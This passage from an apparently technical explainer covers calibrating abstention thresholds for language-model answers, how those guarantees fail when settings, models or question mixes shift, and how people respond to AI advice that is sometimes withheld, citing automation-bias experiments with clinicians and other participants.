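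For other actions, the operator could send a random selection of unanimous proposals to an expert. If the expert checks 299 and finds no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unanimous proposals are wrong.

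## When conditions differ from those of calibration

The limits described so far hold only if new cases are statistically like the calibration cases. New kinds of question, a new model or different text around a question can break that assumption.

### How a limit fails while the threshold stays put

In the example with 500 questions, ranking gave a threshold of 9, so the system acted only when all ten samples matched the model's greedy answer. This happened for 4 of the 100 wrong proposals. For simplicity, suppose every question has two possible one-token answers and, at a temperature of 1, each sample matches the greedy answer with probability 0.73 when that answer is wrong and 0.867 when it is right. All ten samples then match on 4% of wrong proposals (0.73¹⁰) and 24% of right ones, as in the example.

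Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the two probabilities to 0.88 and 0.977. The greedy answers stay the same, so the model is as accurate as before.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals acted on | 4 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| Right proposals acted on | 96 of 400 | 317 of 400 |
| Coverage | 20% | 69% |
| Pass rate of wrong proposals | 4% | 28% |
| Joint error rate | 0.8% | 5.6% |
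| Selective risk | 4% | 8% |

The pass rate is now more than five times the 5% limit. An operator who watches only coverage might think the system has improved, because it answers over three times as many questions. The threshold cannot be raised, because the system already requires a perfect score. To bring the pass rate back below 5%, the system would have to draw 24 samples and require all of them to match.

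Even a better model can break the limit, because self-consistent errors may make up a larger share of its mistakes. In the previous section's example, upgrading to the larger model would raise the pass rate of a system that acts only on unanimous answers from 14% to 45%, although the number of wrong actions would stay the same.

### Changes to settings, questions and prompts

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used conformal prediction, the method behind the robot that asks for help when more than one option remains, to produce sets of answers meant to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. They measured the effect of changing the temperature and the quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

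On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions, the researchers fixed one combination of settings for use. When the threshold was calibrated under those same settings, the answer sets contained the right answer 90% of the time. Thresholds calibrated under other settings lowered this to 64% on average, and the worst threshold for each model gave an average of 51%. The drop was smaller on other benchmarks, and some changes of settings made the answer sets larger than they needed to be. The researchers found no ordering of the settings that predicted how harmful a change would be, so an operator has to test each one.

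A limit can also fail because the mix of questions changes. Suppose 2% of wrong proposals pass on routine incidents and 20% pass on unfamiliar ones. If one in six wrong proposals comes from an unfamiliar incident, 5% pass overall. If half do, 11% pass.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested the effect of raising the share of hard science questions from a third to a half. A single threshold then exceeded a 10% limit on selective risk in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. Without the change, it exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials. In a separate test with the threshold held fixed, prompting Qwen3-4B to reason step by step raised its selective risk from 7.3% to 20.3%, while a more formal wording raised it only to 7.8%. The scores in these tests came from token probabilities, but a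 threshold on agreement can fail in the same ways.

### Thresholds set on one dataset and used on another

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested agreement scores directly by applying thresholds set on one dataset to another. They examined 19 measures of uncertainty on two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Their error measure uses recall, the share of wrong answers that the threshold catches, which is 1 minus the share of wrong proposals that pass.

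For each target recall from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.001, they found a threshold that met the target on 500 calibration questions. They then applied it to 1,000 test questions and recorded how far the recall was from the target. The average recall error is the mean of these differences over the set R of targets:

> Average recall error = (1/|R|) Σ |target recall − achieved recall|

An error of 0.14 means that the pass rate missed its target by an average of 14 percentage points, in either direction. At a target recall of 95%, recall can be at most 5 points too high, so a 14-point miss would mean that 19% of wrong answers passed instead of 5%.

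The table gives the average recall error of the seven agreement-based methods in percentage points, first for Llama-3-8B and then for GPT-4o-mini. TriviaQA and NaturalQA contain factual questions, and GSM8K contains mathematics problems. The methods that compare repeated answers used five samples per question.

| Method | TriviaQA, threshold from TriviaQA | TriviaQA, threshold from NaturalQA | TriviaQA, threshold from GSM8K | GSM8K, threshold from GSM8K | GSM8K, threshold from TriviaQA |
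|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree matrix | 4.1 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 5.1 | 16.9 / 14.2 | 2.4 / 2.4 | 16.0 / 13.0 |
| Degree matrix, per answer | 3.8 / 5.8 | 3.0 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 12.6 | 2.1 / 1.4 | 14.6 / 11.7 |
| Eigenvalue sum | 4.2 / 5.1 | 3.5 / 5.3 | 19.1 / 16.5 | 2.4 / 2.3 | 18.5 / 15.7 |
| Kernel language entropy | 4.7 / 7.6 | 6.2 / 5.6 | 17.3 / 11.5 | 4.5 / 5.4 | 18.7 / 10.1 |
| Eccentricity | 4.0 / 5.7 | 3.7 / 4.9 | 6.9 / 5.0 | 2.3 / 2.8 | 6.4 / 6.1 |
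| Eccentricity, per answer | 4.0 / 6.3 | 3.9 / 4.8 | 9.8 / 5.1 | 2.2 / 2.1 | 8.5 / 6.1 |
| Self-detection | 8.2 / 11.0 | 8.6 / 12.7 | 11.3 / 9.6 | 9.6 / 8.9 | 11.6 / 9.9 |

The degree matrix score averages the similarity of all pairs of samples. Its per-answer version is a graded form of the match count. The eigenvalue sum estimates how many distinct meanings the samples have, and kernel language entropy is a graded form of semantic entropy. Eccentricity measures how far the samples are from their average after a program maps them by similarity. Self-detection compares the answers a model gives to five paraphrases of the question.

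Thresholds from NaturalQA worked about as well on TriviaQA as thresholds from TriviaQA itself. Thresholds moved between factual questions and mathematics worked much worse, with errors of 10 to 19 points for the first four methods. The error for semantic entropy, which Bakman and colleagues class with the methods based on token probabilities, never exceeded 7.3 points.

Eccentricity also held up well, but it may not do so with another model. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examined guarantees on the factual accuracy of answers that draw on retrieved documents. Some scores seemed to hold up when the dataset changed if Qwen3-4B calculated them, but did worse if Llama-3.2-3B did.

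### Typing errors, chat history and misleading text

Bakman and colleagues also altered the text of the questions without changing the right answers. One or two single-character typos made little difference to most of the 19 methods. Putting three earlier questions and answers before the new question also did little harm, except to a method that uses the model's attention patterns. For GPT-4o-mini, earlier mathematics problems improved some scores on new ones.

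However, these tests measured how well the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones, not whether an old threshold still worked. If a longer chat history raised every score by the same amount, the ranking would be unchanged, but more wrong answers would pass a fixed threshold.

Deliberately misleading text did more damage, making many of the scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was especially true of scores based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, while agreement-based scores declined less. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that when apparent peers gave misleading answers, the share of conformal sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74%, although the questions were unchanged. This matters for incident response because a planner reads security logs that an attacker can influence.

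### Recalibration and separate thresholds

Choosing a new threshold from recent local cases restores the original guarantee as long as new cases resemble them. For the step-by-step prompt, recalibration cut Qwen3-4B's selective risk from 20.3% to 6.7%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 67% to 36%.

The same experiments show how many labels recalibration needs. When Llama-3.1-8B moved from MMLU-Pro to the science questions, with a 10% limit on selective risk, 25 labelled science questions were too few to support any threshold. The system could answer 28% of questions with 50 labels, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500. Adding the old calibration cases to the 500 new ones reduced the share it could answer to 42%, probably because MMLU-Pro is harder.

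Recalibrating after a model update can take less work, because the operator can reuse the old questions. If those questions have reference answers, software can grade the new model's proposals, though people would have to judge new recovery actions. If only the temperature has changed and the proposals are greedy answers, even the old labels remain valid, and the operator only has to recalculate the scores.

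Separate thresholds for each domain protect against a change in the mix of questions. If at most 5% of wrong proposals pass in every domain, no mix of domains can raise the overall pass rate for wrong proposals above 5%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports that, in the test with more hard questions, separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions reduced the share of trials over the limit to zero for Qwen and Llama. For Gemma, whose scores separated right and wrong answers poorly, the share fell only from 15% to 11%.

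Setting a separate threshold for each domain requires labelled cases from every domain. With ten domains and a 5% limit on the pass rate, ranking requires at least 190 wrong proposals, 19 in each. The system must also identify the domain of each new case. Separate thresholds do not help when a model update changes the scores within a domain.

### Reweighting old cases

An operator may have many new questions but no labels for them. For this situation, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, train a classifier to distinguish old questions from new ones, then give more weight to the old labelled questions that most resemble the new ones. This works well if similar questions still produce similar scores, but the guarantee weakens as the scores of the heavily weighted old questions diverge from those of the new ones.

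One study tested 16 open models on all 272 ways of calibrating on one subject and testing on another. Without reweighting, the answer sets often contained the right answer less than 90% of the time. Reweighting raised the median rate for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest.

If only a few old cases resemble the new ones, little evidence remains. Suppose ten of 100 past wrong proposals have a weight of 10 and the other 90 have a weight of 0.1. The effective number of cases is

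> (Σw)² / Σw² = 109² / 1,000.9 ≈ 12

Limiting the pass rate to 5% requires at least 19 equally weighted cases. With the safety margin the researchers recommend, the system would always abstain.

Reweighting also cannot correct a change in the scores for the same questions, such as one caused by misleading text, a new temperature or a model update. As Hu and Su point out, every weight is then 1, so the threshold does not move.

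### Monitoring and audits

Software can monitor for changes without labels. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared how often a model chose each option in its latest 50 decisions with how often it had done so before. This test detected 95% to 99% of changes in how often each option was right. Detectors based on confidence or on the input text missed these changes. An alarm shows that something has changed, but labels are needed to determine whether errors have become more common.

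If experts check a random sample of released answers, the operator can estimate selective risk under current conditions and multiply it by coverage to get the joint error rate. This audit cannot measure the pass rate, because it leaves out the wrong proposals that the system withheld. To measure that, experts must also label a sample of withheld proposals. In the temperature example, the pass rate rose sevenfold while selective risk only doubled. An audit of 100 released answers would find about eight errors instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance.

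Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, adjust the threshold continuously, using feedback only on the answers the system gives. Each piece of feedback applies to many thresholds. For example, if an answer with a score of 8 is wrong, every threshold below 8 would have let it through.

The method's guarantee holds even when new questions differ from old ones. Over T questions, the number of wrong answers beyond the target grows at most in proportion to √T, so 100 times as many questions makes the bound on this excess only ten times as large. If coverage stays steady, selective risk therefore approaches the target or falls below it. But this is a long-run average, so the system may make many errors early on or just after a change. The method also needs accurate feedback on every answer, and users may approve a wrong answer that looks convincing.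 It suits low-stakes questions with quick feedback better than irreversible actions.

### Stricter thresholds

An operator who knows which settings a system might use can calibrate a threshold for each and always apply the strictest. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that this restored the 90% target in nearly all of their tests but produced larger answer sets, which would mean more abstention. The operator has to run labelled questions at every setting, and the guarantee covers only those settings.

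Saeed and colleagues tested a stricter threshold under conditions that the calibration had not covered. They calculated one threshold from familiar tasks and another from two additional datasets that represented unfamiliar ones, both with a 10% limit on selective risk. They then tested two small Qwen3 models under nine such conditions, with three training runs each. The threshold from familiar tasks exceeded the limit in 4 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 6 of 27 for the larger. Using whichever threshold was stricter reduced these counts to 3 and 2. Average coverage fell from 60% to 53% for the larger model and hardly changed for the smaller one. The researchers noticed this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

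They also state that no guarantee is possible for changes nobody has seen. On two unfamiliar tasks, sorting bank customers' requests and financial news posts, the smaller model was wrong 30% to 60% of the time even on the 5% of decisions it was most confident about. A stricter confidence threshold would not have made those decisions safe, and the operator would have needed labelled cases from the new tasks to discover this.

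## How people use advice that is sometimes withheld

The error rates described so far measure the system's proposals. When a person makes the decision, what matters is how often that person is wrong. If C is the coverage, a is the person's error rate on questions where the system gives advice, and h is their error rate where it abstains, then

> final error rate = C × a + (1 − C) × h

In the example with 500 questions and a threshold of 7, the system gives 290 answers, 14 of them wrong, and withholds the other 210. The table is calculated as if the person accepts every right answer the system gives.

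| | Errors on advised questions | Errors on withheld questions | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention; person catches 40% of wrong answers | 60 | none withheld | 12% |
| Threshold of 7; person catches 40% of wrong answers and errs on 20% of withheld questions | 8 | 42 | 10% |
| Threshold of 7; person catches no wrong answers and errs on 30% of withheld questions | 14 | 63 | 15% |

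With the threshold at 7, the selective risk is 4.8% regardless of what the person does, but abstaining can lower or raise the final error rate. If the person still catches 40% of the wrong answers, abstaining helps only if they err on fewer than about 25% of the withheld questions. Those questions tend to be hard, and a person who sees mostly good advice may check it less.

### Following wrong advice

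People often fail to catch wrong advice, even after training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. The physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three cases.

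Scores for diagnostic reasoning averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted the model. The flawed recommendations contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the errors did harm only in those cases, they lowered scores there by about 28 points.

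Wang and colleagues cite the trial as a reason for their medical consensus system to pass doubtful questions to a clinician. But the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, and every group received advice, so it doesn't show how well the physicians would have done if the flawed recommendations had been withheld.

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

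A system that withholds doubtful advice also gives people long runs of right answers, which could leave them less prepared for a wrong one. All the radiologists saw the same opening run, though, so the experiment can't show how much that run contributed.

### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

People can also abstain, which is a second safeguard when the system's advice is wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this safeguard in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Stronger models often got most of them right, so the results measure how people respond to wrong advice, not how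 often current models give it.

The table shows the share of questions on which people declined to answer. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI advice on request | 36% | 6% | | |
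| 1b: recorded AI advice on request | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: as 3, but advice appears automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with access to the AI were right on 9.2% of questions, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The advice must therefore have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right. Average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it.

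Incentives helped a little. In the second experiment, they raised the share of right answers among people with AI from 10% to 17% and reduced the number of questions on which people consulted it from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six. The third and fourth experiments showed similar gains in accuracy. But even with incentives, people in the second experiment who had AI were wrong on about 81% of the questions. Their answers would have lost them an average of about 38 cents, compared with 8 cents for people without AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

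Withholding wrong advice might preserve people's willingness to decline, but none of these experiments included an AI that abstained. People may also respond differently to an AI that is usually right.

### Deciding after the system abstains

Developers often estimate the benefit of abstention from separate records of people's decisions and a model's. This assumes that people who learn that a system has abstained decide as they would have without the system. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure. A patient with this condition may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of the three, or none, and each disease has its own treatment.

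The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For six more patients, a model gave a score from 0 to 100 for each disease. One group saw every score. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores, which the software identified from the known diagnoses. The software also withheld a few right scores to imitate an imperfect system. The table covers only the scores that the software marked for withholding.

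| | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Score withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Overall accuracy was 55%, compared with 62% without AI. That difference was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may do these patients more harm than giving an unneeded one.

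Clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other diseases. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and profession. Fatigue may also have contributed, because clinicians always saw the patients without AI first. A real system can't look up the diagnosis, so it would still show some wrong scores.

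Telling people that an AI had abstained helped them in a simpler task. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that an AI had deferred, and the AI's predictions were right for half of them. The researchers varied whether the caption mentioned the deferral and whether it gave the prediction. The table shows how often people were right. The two figures in the bottom row are calculated from the published averages.

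| | Caption doesn't mention deferral | Caption mentions deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 57% | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice made people concentrate harder, but did not measure how long people took. The notice may have been less misleading here than in the clinical study because there was only one yes-or-no question, with no other predictions on the screen.

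The photographs that the AI misclassified were also hard for people. When the caption left out the AI's prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI had classified correctly and on 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing. Volunteers who label the wider collection are right about 96% of the time. An operator who used that average to estimate h would greatly underestimate the final error rate.

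### Trust in the advice that remains

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether abstaining changes how people treat later advice. They had 455 people each make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants made a choice, read the AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two randomly selected decisions and displayed only "No advice available." This group had read beforehand that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help. On the last two decisions, everyone received a recommendation that differed from their first choice.

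The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest adopted these recommendations 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained, and 38.2% if it had always advised. The others adopted them slightly less often if the AI had sometimes abstained (68.1% against 73.4%), though this difference could be due to chance. An operator who looked only at the average could miss the effect on confident users.

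Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to lower mental effort. The self-rated experts reported an effort of 2.1 on a five-point scale with abstention and 2.6 without it. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 points of the roughly 15-point difference. They found no evidence that abstention increased the self-rated experts' confidence in the AI.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. The experiment therefore could not test whether confident users also accept more of the wrong advice that passes a threshold. If they do, abstention weakens their checking of wrong advice, which most needs it.

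### When referrals are frequent

A stricter threshold refers more questions to people, and the model's withheld answer is right for a larger share of them. In the example with 500 questions, a threshold of 5 refers 100 questions, and the withheld answer is right for 38% of them. A threshold of 7 refers 210, with 59% right, and a threshold of 9 refers 400, with 76% right. An expert who sees the withheld answers and finds most of them right may start approving them without much thought.

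Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI results because reconciling them with their own judgement took too much effort. They also cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer recommendations when they receive too many alerts. Frequent referrals could have a similar effect. If so, the cost rule's fixed cost per referral would be too low for a strict threshold.

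Deferred cases also take longer than average. Bondi and colleagues estimate that deferring 1% of a month's 109,000 wildlife photographs would take people at most three hours, compared with 302 hours to review them all at 10 seconds each. But they also estimate that an easy photograph takes about one second, which would reduce the total to about 33 hours. The deferred 1% would take up to about 9% of that time, and the system would save about 30 hours instead of 299.

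None of these experiments varied how often the system abstained. Bondi and colleagues used only deferred photographs, Jabbour and colleagues withheld at least one score for half of the patients in the AI stage, and Wolczynski and colleagues withheld advice on a quarter of the decisions.

### A bare refusal or the conflicting candidates

When the system abstains, it can display only a notice that it has no advice, or it can also show the proposal it withheld. The wildlife experiment suggests that the better choice depends on how often the withheld proposals are right. Showing people the AI's prediction without mentioning the deferral raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. With effects of that size, showing withheld proposals helps only if more than 63% of them are right (8.7/(5.1 + 8.7)). In the example, that would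 favour hiding them at a threshold of 5 and showing them at 9. The break-even point would differ in other tasks.

Conflicting candidate answers may mislead people less than a single prediction. In the infected server example, an expert who sees "wipe the disk", "copy it first" and "restore the backup" learns that the order of the steps is in doubt. If one candidate includes the reason that wiping destroys evidence, the expert can check that claim. But the right action may not be on the list, and a wrong candidate may have the most persuasive reason. If two of three candidates match, the expert may also treat the match as a majority vote.

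Showing the expert the planner's predicted recovery times could make the expert rely too much on its recommendations. In preliminary results from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people seemed to override fewer wrong recommendations when they saw predicted outcomes, while their overall accuracy stayed at about 66%. An operator could ask the expert to choose an action before seeing the candidates, so that the candidates don't influence the expert's first judgement.

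None of these experiments compared a bare refusal with several conflicting candidate answers and their reasons, and none used disagreement among samples to decide when to abstain. A direct test would randomly assign people to work without AI, with constant advice, with bare refusals when samples disagree, or with the conflicting candidates shown instead. It would vary the disagreement threshold within the last two groups. It would also let people answer "I don't know" and would count the errors in their final decisions. The test would need to run for weeks, because participants in the three experiments on withheld advice spent only about 15 to 30 minutes on the task, which is too short to show how checking habits change.
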